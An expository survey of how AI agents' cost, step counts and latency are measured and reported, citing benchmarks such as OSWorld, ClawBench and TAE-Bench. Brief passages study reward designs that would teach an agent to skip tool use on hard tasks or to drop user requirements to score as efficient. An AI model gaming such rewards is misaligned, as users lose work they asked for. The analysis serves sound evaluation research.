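An extra call is worthwhile if it might change what the agent does next and if the possible mistake is serious enough. Suppose a check costs $c$, finds a mistake with probability $q$, and the mistake would otherwise cost $L$. The check is worth making when

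$$qL > c$$

If an agent has the wrong delivery address once in 200 orders and a wrong delivery costs $5, checking the address is worth up to 2.5 cents per order. In 199 of the 200 orders, the check will only confirm what the agent already believed. Someone who reads one of those trajectories will see a call that achieved nothing, and the call would count as redundant in an evidence graph. To judge such calls fairly, a tester has to look at many runs, including the rare ones in which the check prevented a mistake.

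Longer trajectories can have better results. In WebShop, the best human shoppers visited about 11 pages and succeeded twice as often as an agent that visited about five. But checking helps only if the agent acts on what it finds. In a TAE-Bench spreadsheet task, Qwen3.8-Max found an empty formula cell, printed its location and submitted the file unchanged. Qwen4-Max started with a worse draft, but it found the gaps, repaired them and checked every period again.

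Long trajectories can also include wasted calls. In a task about wind and solar power, Kimi-K3 made 19 requests to zoom in on an image without saying which part it wanted. Eleven failed and the other eight returned the whole image. It used 70 calls in all, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro used 29. In a different task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro wasted effort by refining measurements from a graph after it had already printed every value it needed.

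The TAE-Bench results favour shorter trajectories more often than longer ones. Liu and colleagues looked at 22 pairs of related models in which one was clearly more accurate. On the tasks that both models solved, the more accurate one used fewer calls in 19 of the pairs. This suggests that better models find more direct routes, but it doesn't show that making an agent use fewer calls would make it more accurate.

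### What happens when training rewards short trajectories?

Developers can reward short trajectories directly. According to Liu and colleagues, the makers of MiMo-V2.6 penalised successful runs that were too long. The restriction to successful runs matters because in GRPO, a common training method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training strengthens the choices it made in attempts that scored above the group's average.

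*EchoMERIT* (2026), which trained an agent to analyse heart scans, describes a problem with applying penalties to failed attempts as well as successful ones. Suppose three attempts all give the wrong answer, and penalties for retries and tool errors leave them with rewards of −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5. The average is −0.3, so the first attempt is 0.2 above it. Training then makes the choices in that attempt more likely, although its answer was wrong. An attempt with no tool calls would have no errors to penalise and could get the highest reward, which would teach the model to do nothing when a task is hard.

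The timing of penalties on tool use may matter too. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), training on arithmetic puzzles raised the average number of working tool calls per attempt from less than one to about one, and accuracy also rose. This is a small increase on a simple task, but a penalty on every call would have worked against it.

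Pressure to finish quickly can also have good effects. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), agents learned to operate computer programs with a fixed limit on steps and no separate reward for being brief. Attempts that finished in time earned more reward than those that ran out of steps, and the agents learned to send several actions in one turn, which made trajectories about 40% shorter. They combined predictable actions, such as clicking through the File and Export menus, but still took actions one at a time when they needed to see the result, such as a dialog box. They did the same kind of work in fewer turns, apparently without giving up the checks.

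Rewarding only short successes still depends on whether the checker detects what a shorter run left out. In one *RideWay* task, the customer asked for a male driver and no smoking, then changed the time of the ride. One agent used ten calls and applied the preferences again to both bookings, while another used five and dropped them. The judges passed both attempts, and the efficiency formula ranked the five-call attempt higher, so training on that score would have favoured dropping the customer's preferences.

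## Where does an agent's time go, and what makes it slow?

An agent's time goes to running the model, running tools, sending data over the network, and sometimes pausing on purpose, such as to let a page load. Each needs a different remedy, so a developer can't tell from the total latency what to fix.

*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) uses a simple formula for the time that models and tools take. Extended to several rounds and with deliberate pauses added, it becomes

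$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\phi_i + \frac{o_i}{\rho_i}\right) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell_j + w$$

Here $n$ is the number of generation rounds, and $\phi_i$ is the delay before the first token of reply $i$, which covers the network, any queue at the provider's server and the processing of the prompt. Reply $i$ has $o_i$ tokens, which the model writes at $\rho_i$ tokens per second. There are $m$ tool calls, call $j$ takes $\ell_j$ seconds, and $w$ is the total time spent on deliberate waits.

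Suppose filing Beck's email takes three rounds, with a one-second wait before each reply, 200 output tokens in total at 50 tokens per second, and one second in total for mailbox requests. The job takes $3 + 4 + 1 = 8$ seconds. A model that generates tokens twice as fast would save two seconds. If the mailbox requests took 20 seconds instead, the job would take 27 seconds, and the user would hardly notice the two seconds saved.

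### When should the clock start?

Aggarwal and colleagues start the clock when the agent receives the instruction and stop it when the agent finishes or reaches a limit. They don't count the time spent preparing the virtual machine, starting the agent or grading the result. Grading happens only in tests, so no user would wait for it.

Setup can take a large share of the total time and has little to do with the agent. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 attempts at software repairs. Preparing the container and starting the agent took 31% to 48% of the total time, mostly because the disk images were several gigabytes. Including setup also makes agents look more similar in speed. If one agent works for 60 seconds and another for 120, adding a minute of setup to both makes the second take 1.5 times as long as the first instead of twice as long.

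Excluding setup time is harder to justify for a service that starts a new machine for every request, because its users have to wait for the setup. But a company can shorten that wait by keeping machines ready, without changing the agent.

### Model or tools?

In many published measurements, the model takes most of the time. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two open-weight models on five sets of tasks, and the model accounted for 71% to 98% of the running time. The tools' share was highest on GAIA, whose general questions often require fetching web pages. *JS²* (2026) reports that the model's share ranged from 60% on one set of web-search questions to 99.9% on short programming problems, where running the finished code takes almost no time.

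Other agents spend most of their time outside the model. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten applications and found that tools and environments took the largest or joint-largest share of the time in five. An agent that ran machine-learning experiments spent 90% of its time waiting for them to finish. An agent working on OSWorld tasks spent over 70% of its time on the simulated desktop.

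That last figure doesn't hold for all OSWorld agents. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort averaged 89.5 seconds per OSWorld task, of which the desktop took 13.8 seconds, or 15%. The two studies used different models, harnesses and servers, so neither share applies to desktop work in general.

### Why averages need percentiles

A few very slow calls can dominate an agent's running time. *SPORK* (2026) reports that on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the median tool call took 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% took at least 70 seconds. If slow calls occur independently, an agent that makes 20 calls has a 64% chance of at least one delay this long ($1 - 0.95^{20}$).

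The duration of whole attempts also varies. Zheng and colleagues ran the same repair task three times, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds because the agent found a different solution each time. In their attempts with Claude Haiku 4.5, tools took an average of 19.8% of the time after setup, but the median was 11.6%.

The mean is still useful because it determines how long a thousand tasks will occupy a machine. The median better describes a typical wait, and a high percentile shows how bad the wait can get. A high percentile needs plenty of data, though, because on a test of 50 tasks the 95th percentile depends on the slowest two or three.

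### Forty minutes to create an account

In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) timed two leading agents of the day on 39 OSWorld tasks. They describe their work as the first study of how computer-use agents spend their time. They released it in 2025 and presented it at the MLSys conference in 2026.

At each step, Agent S2 used GPT-4.1 to plan the next move, a small vision model to find the right place on the screen (*grounding*), and then GPT-4.1 again to check whether the action had worked (*reflection*). GTA1 used o3 to propose several possible moves at once, then called o3 again to choose between them (*judging*). The table shows the average share of time each activity took.

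| Activity | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 53.5% | 74.6% |
| Reflection | 33.6% | Not used |
| Judging | Not used | 22.5% |
| Grounding | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Retrieving past experience | 3.1% | Not used |
| Screenshots and actions | 3.3% | 1.1% |

(The published averages for Agent S2 add up to slightly less than 100%.)

One task was to create a user account that could access only one folder. Agent S2 succeeded in 50 steps, which took more than 40 minutes. GTA1 succeeded in 54 steps but took almost twice as long, because each step involved several planning calls and a judgment.

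Later steps also took up to three times as long, because the server needed more time to process the growing prompt. Prompt caching has since changed this for many agents. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, the server had already stored 85% to 99.5% of the input, and writing the output took 91% to 98.6% of the model's time. Those agents worked mainly with text and commands, so the figures may differ for agents that read many screenshots.

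The table shows which activity was running, but a different one may have caused the delay. GTA1 often planned the right click but got the coordinates wrong, then planned the same click again. On a task to make Bing the default search engine, it wasted 72 of its 100 steps in such loops, the longest of which took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. When Abhyankar and colleagues attributed the extra steps to the grounding errors that caused them, grounding's share of the time rose from 2% to 12%. A developer who looked only at the original breakdown might have tried to speed up planning, when a better grounding model would have made some of that planning unnecessary.

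### How many steps did the task need?

Abhyankar and colleagues wrote a short sequence of human actions for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks to find out how many of the agents' steps were necessary. Two computer-science students worked from the sources behind the tasks, checked each other's sequences, and carried them out on the virtual machine to confirm that they passed. The students generally avoided scripts, so an agent that writes code can sometimes finish in fewer steps.

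They counted each route both in single actions and in groups of actions that a person could carry out from one screenshot, such as clicking a field, typing and pressing Enter. Spreadsheet tasks averaged 13.2 single actions but 4.5 groups.

The *weighted efficiency score* compares an agent's steps with this reference:

$$\text{WES} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\frac{h_i}{a_i}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{fail}}}{S}\right)$$

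The first bracket works much like SPL, where $r_i$ marks success or failure, $h_i$ is the number of steps in the human route and $a_i$ is the number of steps the agent took. The second bracket lowers the score of an agent that takes many steps on tasks it fails, where $\bar{a}_{\text{fail}}$ is its average number of steps on those tasks and $S$ is its step limit.

Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 succeeded on 41.4% of tasks but scored only 15.6% when every action counted as a step. For example, if its successes took twice as many steps as the human routes, the first bracket would be $0.414 \times 0.5$, or 20.7%. If its failures used a quarter of the 50-step limit on average, the second bracket would be 0.75, and the score would be about 15.5%. Its actual score against the grouped routes, which are shorter, was 9.6%.

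Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that the leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. These figures come from dividing 41.4 by 15.6 and by 9.6, so they include the penalty for slow failures as well as extra steps on successful tasks. An agent could also score 15.6% if its successes were nearly as short as the human routes but its failures used 60% of the limit. The study shows that these agents wasted a lot of effort, but these figures don't directly measure how much longer their successful routes were.

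The penalty also depends on a setting the developer chooses. An agent whose failed runs average 30 steps loses 60% of its score under a 50-step limit but only 30% under a 100-step limit, for the same behavior. The score also measures time in steps, although GTA1's steps took much longer than Agent S2's.

Combining success and efficiency in one score can also change the ranking. InfantAgent succeeded on more tasks than UI-TARS-72B-DPO (35.0% against 23.7%) but had a lower efficiency score (8.4% against 11.0%). Newer agents have overtaken all of these, and several configurations now score around 90% on a selection of OSWorld tasks. GPT-6 Astra at low effort averages 5.9 groups of actions per task, close to the two to five in the grouped human routes for most programs.

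### Fifty-six configurations on the same machines

Aggarwal and colleagues built cua-speedrun to make agents' times comparable. Every agent works on the same kind of virtual machine, through the same interface, and the software separately records how long the desktop takes to carry out actions and return screenshots. The remaining time, including calls to the model, counts as the agent's.

Running all of OSWorld would be slow and expensive, so the evaluation used 50 tasks that preserve the ranking of agents on a larger set of 295. It covered 56 configurations, each a combination of model, harness and reasoning effort. The table shows some of the results. The score includes partial credit, and all other figures are averages per task. A *batch* is one request from the agent that may contain several actions.

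| Configuration | Score | Time | Model cost | Output tokens | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 87.6% | 86 s | $0.39 | 1,795 | 14.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s | $0.53 | 1,579 | 5.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 89.6% | 101 s | $0.64 | 1,593 | 6.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.71 | 2,060 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 | 1,564 | 16.6 |
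| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 91.6% | 250 s | $0.22 | 5,365 | 27.2 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 444 s | $0.50 | 10,435 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, low | 33.6% | 492 s | $1.40 | 1,598 | 39.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, medium | 57.6% | 268 s | $0.59 | 4,125 | 28.3 |

Kimi K3 at maximum effort and GPT-6 Astra at high effort score the same, but Kimi takes 4.4 times as long. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort matches the score and time of Astra's highest setting and costs 11 cents instead of 71. A user who cares about speed could still prefer Astra at low effort, which finishes in 90 seconds and scores less than a point lower.

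Gemini 3.8 Flash matches Astra on shorter tasks but not on longer ones. On 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, Gemini scores 35.3% at low effort, while Astra scores 68.2% at low effort and 76.9% at its highest setting. At medium effort, Gemini scores 59.9% and takes 34 minutes and $2.91 per task. Astra at high effort scores 75.0% and takes 15 minutes and $7.39.

The costs cover only calls to the model. A slow agent also occupies a rented machine for longer, including while it waits for the model. The rent is usually small for an ordinary desktop, but it can exceed the cost of the model calls when the machine is expensive. Chang and colleagues estimated that the rented computing environment made up over 99% of the cost for the agent that ran machine-learning experiments.

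### When more thinking saves time

An agent can finish sooner when its model thinks more at each step. Raising Gemini 3 Flash Preview's effort from low to medium cut the average time from 492 to 268 seconds and the average number of model replies from 56 to 32.5, while the score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. The cost also fell by more than half. At low effort, the agent repeated actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations instead of typing it.

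At medium effort, each reply contained over four times as many tokens, but the time per reply averaged between eight and nine seconds at both settings. The extra tokens therefore added little time to each round, and avoiding 23 rounds saved almost four minutes.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar effect with Gemma, an open-weight model. On data-analysis tasks it averaged 108.8 turns with thinking switched off and 18.0 with it on. Without thinking, it tried to edit files 2,757 times across all the tasks, and 95% of those edits failed.

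Once an agent makes good choices, more thinking can add time without improving its score. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on OSWorld at both low and medium effort, but medium doubled the time and cost. The model may have had little room to improve. Four configurations have exactly this score, and Astra never fully completed six of the 50 tasks in five runs at low effort, so the remaining tasks may be unusually hard or faulty. On the harder OSWorld 2.0 tasks, moving from low to medium effort raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 35.3% to 59.9%. Moving from medium to high added less than half a point and took 49% more time.

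Extra thinking can raise the average time over all tasks in two ways: by slowing the agent on tasks it could already do, and by turning quick failures into long successes. To separate these effects, Aggarwal and colleagues looked at the five OSWorld 2.0 tasks that Gemini 3.8 Flash completed at every effort setting. Those tasks took 1,291 seconds at low effort, 1,364 at medium and 3,024 at high. Five tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but high effort more than doubled the time on tasks the agent also completed at low effort.

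### How a faster desktop slowed the agent down

Desktop tests usually wait after each action before taking a screenshot. OSWorld's software waits two seconds, and a click takes about 2.5 seconds in all. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that returns the screenshot after a click in about 28 milliseconds, then ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort five times with each version.

| Average per task | Normal | Fast |
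|---|---|---|
| Desktop carrying out actions and returning screenshots | 12.7 s | 0.3 s |
| Waits that the agent requested | 1.1 s | 4.7 s |
| Agent, including model calls | 75.7 s | 93.9 s |
| Total | 89.5 s | 99.0 s |
| Batches of actions | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Model cost | $0.53 | $0.91 |

The faster desktop saved 12.3 seconds but added 21.8 seconds elsewhere, because a screenshot can now arrive before the program has responded. In one attempt, the agent opened the "Save As" window but received a screenshot without it. The agent took no other action before requesting a second screenshot 5.8 seconds later, which showed the window. The old two-second delay had given programs time to respond, though a tenth of a second would probably have been enough in this case.

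The increase is unlikely to be chance, because the average time varied by only two to four seconds between runs of the same version. However, it was measured with only one model at one setting. A model trained on fast desktops could learn to request short pauses, and then the faster software might save time.

### Steps, tokens and time

In the desktop experiments, these measures are poor substitutes for one another. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash Preview both write about 1,600 tokens per task at low effort, but one takes 127 seconds and the other 492. At low effort, Claude Opus 5 sends more than twice as many batches as Astra and writes more tokens, but finishes slightly sooner.

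An agent can also take fewer actions and still be slower. Aggarwal and colleagues made Astra, at its highest effort, take a new screenshot after every action, so each batch held only one action. Its score stayed the same and it took 16.5 actions instead of 19.9, but the number of batches rose from 7.1 to 16.5 and the average time from 127 to 183 seconds. Grouping actions doesn't always save time, though. When Kimi K3 could send several tool calls at once, it became slower at high effort and faster at maximum effort.

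Time per request is also a poor substitute for total time. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) used a small model by default and called a larger one when the small one seemed stuck or had reached an important point. Pairing the small EvoCUA-8B with Kimi K2.5 cut the time per request by 46%, from 8.3 seconds with Kimi alone to 4.5. But the pair took more steps, 25.2 instead of 22.4, so the saving over a whole task would be nearer 39%. The pair succeeded on 58.2% of tasks, compared with 60.1% for Kimi alone.

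### Does latency measure the agent or the server?

These times depend on the provider's computers as well as on the agent. A model can become faster when its provider buys more chips, and slower when more people are using it. Neither change affects the number of tokens or steps the agent takes to finish a task.

A model can write much more slowly when many agents share its server. Yuan and colleagues ran the same command-line tasks with the same model on one server, changing only the number of agents running at once. With 15 agents, the model wrote 30 tokens per second for each request. With 20, the server ran out of room for stored prompts and the speed fell to 17, and with 25 it fell to 10.

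Long queues also slow agents down. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when 32 agent sessions ran on one graphics processor, 5% of requests waited about eight seconds or longer before the model started processing them.

The server setup can change which part of an agent appears slow. Chang and colleagues varied how many requests a desktop agent's server handled at once. With one request, the model took 7 milliseconds per token, and the desktop accounted for most of the time. With four, the model took 30 milliseconds per token and became the slowest part. In another experiment, they moved the parts of a document-search system onto separate machines and sent it ten requests at once. Network transfer, which had been negligible, then took 67.5% of the time.

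Standardised infrastructure removes some of these differences. cua-speedrun gives every agent the same virtual machine and the same delays after each action. It also corrects faults in how the software passed on keystrokes. With a common older method, 11 of 94 kinds of input failed, for example by typing ">" when the agent had asked for "<". Noticing and repairing such an error adds to an agent's measured time, even though the agent didn't cause it.

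Researchers who test a commercial model over the internet can't control the provider's servers. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their times reflect conditions when they ran the tests. As a partial check, they recalculated each agent's time as if every model wrote 100 tokens per second. Claude Opus 5 had finished slightly ahead of Astra at low effort, but the recalculation put Astra ahead. The small gap between them is therefore weak evidence about which agent works more efficiently.

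The recalculation is rough, because it ignores network delay, queues and the time a model takes to process its prompt. It would give Astra at low effort about 30 seconds per task, a third of the measured time, and it favours agents that send many short requests. It still helps show which differences in speed are likely to remain on equal hardware. At 100 tokens per second, Kimi K3 at maximum effort would take 104 seconds just to generate its output, which is longer than Astra's total measured time at high effort. Slow servers may have contributed to Kimi's 444 seconds, but it would probably still be much slower on equal hardware.

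The objection is strongest for a researcher who wants to know whether a new method makes agents more efficient. Someone choosing a product has to use the provider's servers, so server speed is part of what they are buying. For a buyer, the main risk is that the measurement is out of date or was taken in a different region or at a quieter time of day.

Tests also leave out the time that agents spend waiting for people. Chang and colleagues examined a day of records from a coding agent in commercial use, covering 35,037 sessions. In the median session, the agent worked for 20% of the time and the session was otherwise idle, for example while the agent waited for an approval or a further instruction. The service kept stored prompts for five minutes, and 59% of sessions lost theirs at least once. When the user came back after such a loss, the server had to process the whole conversation again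 before the agent could reply. This delay does not occur in a benchmark with no pauses.

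## How should success, cost, length and time be reported together?

Testers can report success, cost and time in separate columns. The table does this for three invented agents, then combines each agent's results into a single score for each of three different buyers.

| Agent | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Time per attempt | Score, overnight job | Score, valuable job | Score, waiting customer |
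|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | $0.80 | 10 min | $1.00 | $17.20 | $0.00 |
| B | 80% | $0.20 | 12 min | $1.40 | $15.80 | $0.20 |
| C | 70% | $0.30 | 1 min | $1.10 | $13.70 | $1.00 |

Separate columns keep all the information but leave the reader to weigh the measures against each other. A Pareto frontier can narrow the choice, but here it excludes no agent, because A succeeds most often, B is cheapest and C is fastest. Adding more measures usually leaves more agents on the frontier.

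A buyer can also set a limit on one measure and choose the best agent on another. B is the cheapest agent that succeeds at least 75% of the time, and C is the most successful agent that finishes within two minutes. Limits suit a fixed budget or deadline, but a 75% minimum would exclude an agent that succeeds 74% of the time, however cheap it is. *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (2026), a test of agents on environmental mapping tasks, sets a cost budget for each task but doesn't fail an agent for exceeding it, so readers can decide afterwards whether to apply the limit.

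The scores in the table come from a simple formula:

$$\text{score} = Vp - c - wt$$

Here $V$ is what a success is worth to the buyer, $p$ the success rate, $c$ the cost of an attempt, $t$ its length in minutes and $w$ the cost of waiting one minute. For the overnight job, a success is worth $2 and waiting costs nothing. For the valuable job, a success is worth $20. For the waiting customer, a success is worth $2 and each minute costs 10 cents. Each buyer has a different best agent, and the ranking for the valuable job is the reverse of the ranking for the waiting customer.

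The best argument for a single score is that a buyer has to choose one agent, and so has to weigh the measures somehow. Writing the weights down makes them easier to question. A developer who wants software to search hundreds of settings also needs one number to maximise.

However, only the buyer knows $V$ and $w$. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether agents spend money sensibly, combines the money wasted on payments and on research into one figure, weighting them equally. Someone who wants an agent only for payments needs a different figure. *RideWay*'s utility score and OSWorld-Human's weighted efficiency score have the same problem. A leaderboard can avoid it by publishing the separate measures and letting readers enter their own weights.

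### How failed runs distort an average

Suppose two agents each solve 60 of 100 tasks and take 10 steps on every task they solve. One gives up on the other 40 tasks after 4 steps, and the other continues until it reaches a limit of 30. Their average lengths are

$$\frac{60 \times 10 + 40 \times 4}{100} = 7.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{60 \times 10 + 40 \times 30}{100} = 18$$

The second agent seems to take more than twice as many steps to do the same work, although the two agents' successful runs are identical. Its average of 18 steps is still a fair measure of what it uses up, and whoever pays for the failures should care about it. But that average depends partly on the step limit the tester sets, and with a limit of 60 it could rise to 30. The first agent's average would fall to 6.4 steps if it solved only 40 tasks, so getting worse would make it look more efficient.

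*M-Plan* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out this problem in WebShop, where most failures come from buying the wrong product early. Averaging only the successful runs instead favours agents that solve only the easy tasks. On a set of planning puzzles, an earlier method called HiPlan averaged 13.5 steps per successful run and M-Plan averaged 15.4, but HiPlan solved 22% of the puzzles and M-Plan solved 53%.

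The M-Plan researchers divide the average length of a success by the success rate, which gives 60.7 for HiPlan and 29.2 for M-Plan. This reverses the ranking but still ignores the steps in failed runs. In the invented example, both agents score 16.7, although one uses 12.7 steps per success and the other uses 30, counting failed runs. Reports would be clearer if they gave the success rate, the average for successes and the average for failures. Readers could work out the other figures from those three.

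### Short failures and long ones

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks on live websites, such as ordering food or applying for a job. (This is a different test from ClawsBench, the set of office tasks described earlier.) The software blocks the final request, so no real order goes through, and an LLM judge decides whether the agent succeeded. Each attempt can last up to 30 minutes. The table covers five of the models, and its last column shows the cost per attempt divided by the success rate.

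| Model | Success rate | Median time, successes | Median time, failures | Timed out | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 698 s | 540 s | 17.0% | $7.51 | $22.53 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 669 s | 620 s | 5.2% | $1.02 | $3.90 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 1,089 s | 1,829 s | 48.4% | $0.64 | $2.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 437 s | 188 s | 3.9% | $1.91 | $29.22 |
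| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 313 s | 460 s | 7.2% | $0.11 | $3.37 |

Sonnet's failures were shorter than its successes, while GLM-5's failures were much longer than its successes because nearly half its runs timed out. GLM-5's median time was 2.9 times Sonnet's over all runs (1,734 seconds against 593), but 1.6 times Sonnet's over successful runs. The median time of GLM-5's failures reflects the 30-minute limit and gives little indication of how long the agent would have continued.

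Whether a failure counts as short can depend on whether length is measured in time or tool calls. Sonnet's failures took less time than its successes but used more tool calls, with a median of 120 for failures and 64 for successes. This may be partly because the times cover all 153 runs, while the call counts leave out runs that never got started.

### What cost per success assumes

Cost per success seems to solve the problem of failed runs, since it charges them to the successes. Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, write it in a form that separates the two:

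$$C_{\text{success}} = C_{\text{pass}} + \frac{1-p}{p}\,C_{\text{fail}}$$

$C_{\text{pass}}$ and $C_{\text{fail}}$ are the average resource use of a successful and a failed run, and $(1-p)/p$ is the expected number of failures for each success. The paper applies the formula to energy, but it works equally well for money, tokens or time. When an agent seldom succeeds, failed runs account for most of the total, so raising the success rate saves more than reducing what each run uses.

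The cost-per-success formula assumes that someone can recognise each failure at no cost. In ClawBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite costs less per success than Qwen 3.5, despite failing about 30 times for every success. If recognising each failure costs the user 2 cents, that advantage disappears. If it costs $1, Flash Lite's cost per success rises to about $33 and Qwen's to less than $7. The ranking is also uncertain because Flash Lite succeeded on only five tasks, so its true cost per success could be anywhere from about $1.50 to $8.

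Cost per success also depends on whether retrying eventually works. *Efficient Agents* (2025) defines it separately for each problem, so it is infinite for a problem the agent can never solve. Dividing total spending by total successes hides these unsolved problems. On ClawBench, 68 of the 153 tasks were solved by none of the eight models, and spending another $2.65 to run GLM-5 again would not solve one of them.

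Even when these assumptions hold, the agent with the lowest cost per success isn't always the best choice. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) compares four configurations on 300 programming tasks. The most successful solved 76.7% at 52 cents per attempt, or 68 cents per success. The cheapest solved 65.7% at 10 cents per attempt, or 16 cents per success. Over 100 tasks, the more expensive configuration would solve 11 more for about an extra $42, or $3.80 each. It is the better choice if a success is worth more than $3.80 to the buyer and failures do no other harm. By the same calculation, each additional success from using Sonnet instead of GLM-5 in ClawBench costs about $75.

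### Comparing only the tasks that both agents solve

An agent's successful runs can be longer on average simply because it solves more hard tasks. Suppose two agents each solve the same 50 easy tasks in 5 steps per task, and the second also solves 20 hard tasks in 25 steps each. The first agent's successful runs average 5 steps and the second's average 10.7, even though both take the same number of steps on the tasks they both solve. Comparing agents only on tasks that both solve, as Liu and colleagues did with pairs of models in TAE-Bench, removes this bias.

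But the comparison leaves out the hard tasks, where agents may differ most. If the weaker agent took 100 steps on each of the 20 hard tasks before failing, comparing only the shared tasks would not show it. Hard tasks also tend to use more output tokens when an agent does solve them. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) looked at 346 command-line tasks that agents had solved at least once, and found the successful run with the fewest output tokens for each. The median for these runs was 24,829 tokens on the harder tasks and 12,388 on the easier ones. The calculation excluded tasks that no agent had solved.

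When agents are compared only on the tasks they all solved, adding a weak agent leaves fewer tasks, which can change how two stronger agents compare. In ClawBench, no task was solved by all eight models, so the full group can't be compared this way. Comparing two agents at a time keeps more tasks. A tester can also compare them on every task, including failures, so that readers see both how directly the agents succeed and how many steps and how much time and money they use when they fail.

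### Do these measures show how an agent behaves?

People who argue that cost, length and time are needed to describe an agent's behaviour may mean that these measures matter to anyone who pays or waits, or that they show how the agent works.

A large bill or a long wait is part of what the user gets, just as a wrong answer is. Mohammadi and colleagues put cost and latency in the same category as task completion. They call this category "agent behavior", meaning the agent's performance as a user sees it from outside. They put tool use and planning in a separate category about how the agent reaches its goals.

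There is less support for the claim that these measures reveal how an agent works, because they are totals. Different runs can have the same number of steps, and *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) treats trajectory length as a reflection of how complex the task is.

Totals can still rule out some explanations for failure. Failed runs of Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash used more calls than successful ones, so Zhang and colleagues argue that these agents didn't fail simply because they explored too little. GPT-5.4 averaged only 13 calls per task and seldom succeeded, which suggests that it stopped early. The researchers needed other records to confirm this, and found that the agent had exited in 85 of its 153 runs.

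They also read 26 of Sonnet's failed runs. In eight, a website's bot defences had blocked the agent, and in seven it had stopped just before the final submission. Others got stuck at a login page or chose the wrong product. In one run, Sonnet put a cleanser and a serum in the cart, went to the checkout and was halfway through typing the street address when the run ended. The totals for that run, 121 actions and 173 seconds, don't show where it stopped.

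A count of repeated actions may not show why an agent repeated them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* distinguishes an agent that repeats itself because it has no other plan from one that has a workable plan but doesn't notice that its last action did nothing. Both might click the same dead button twenty times. Step counts and costs also wouldn't show whether a recorded failure was the agent's fault. The researchers examined the reasoning, actions and screenshots from 150 recorded failures and concluded that 15.3% were not, because either the agent had succeeded and the checker was wrong, or the task was broken.

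Reading trajectories also has limits. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* that the tools developers use to compare runs can't yet establish which step or decision caused a difference in outcome. Experiments can sometimes give better evidence of the cause. In one of the power-electronics tests by Li and colleagues, a model that had to submit controller settings in a single attempt passed 3 of 160 runs. When it could see a simulation of each proposal and adjust one setting per round, it passed 15 of 16. The lack of feedback was probably a large part of the problem, although the second version also made the agent work in smaller steps.

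Cost, length and time are therefore better at showing that two agents differ than at explaining why. They belong in any description of an agent, but someone who wants to fix the agent also needs its trajectories and often has to run an experiment.

### What should a report include?

Li and colleagues compare a success rate to a figure on an engineering datasheet, which means little without its test conditions. For an agent, the most important conditions are:

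- **Limits on steps, tokens and time.** When Li and colleagues asked a model to build power converters in a simulator, a larger token budget raised its passes from 1 of 48 runs to 32 of 62.
- **The harness and its version.** A score belongs to the model and harness together, and Yehudai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks don't separate the two.
- **Reasoning effort.** Turning reasoning on raised one model's success rate from 17% to 67% on the same kind of task in Li and colleagues' tests.
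- **The number of runs and the uncertainty.** *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) makes 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) uses three attempts at each of 40 tasks and calculates margins of error by repeatedly drawing new samples of tasks. It samples whole tasks because three attempts at the same task tell a tester less than attempts at three different tasks.
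- **Token counts and prices.** Cached input needs a separate count, for the reasons given earlier. *Shortening agent skills* also calculates costs without the caching discount and with the same token price for both models, so readers can see how much of a saving comes from prices.
- **How failures enter the averages.** *SpatialBench* (2025), a biology test, counts crashes and runs of more than 100 steps as failures, and includes the time and money they used before they stopped. Li and colleagues rerun attempts that faulty equipment interrupted and leave the originals out. If 60 of 100 attempts pass and 10 crash through no fault of the agent, the success rate is 60% under the first policy and about 67% under the second.

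### What do papers and leaderboards publish?

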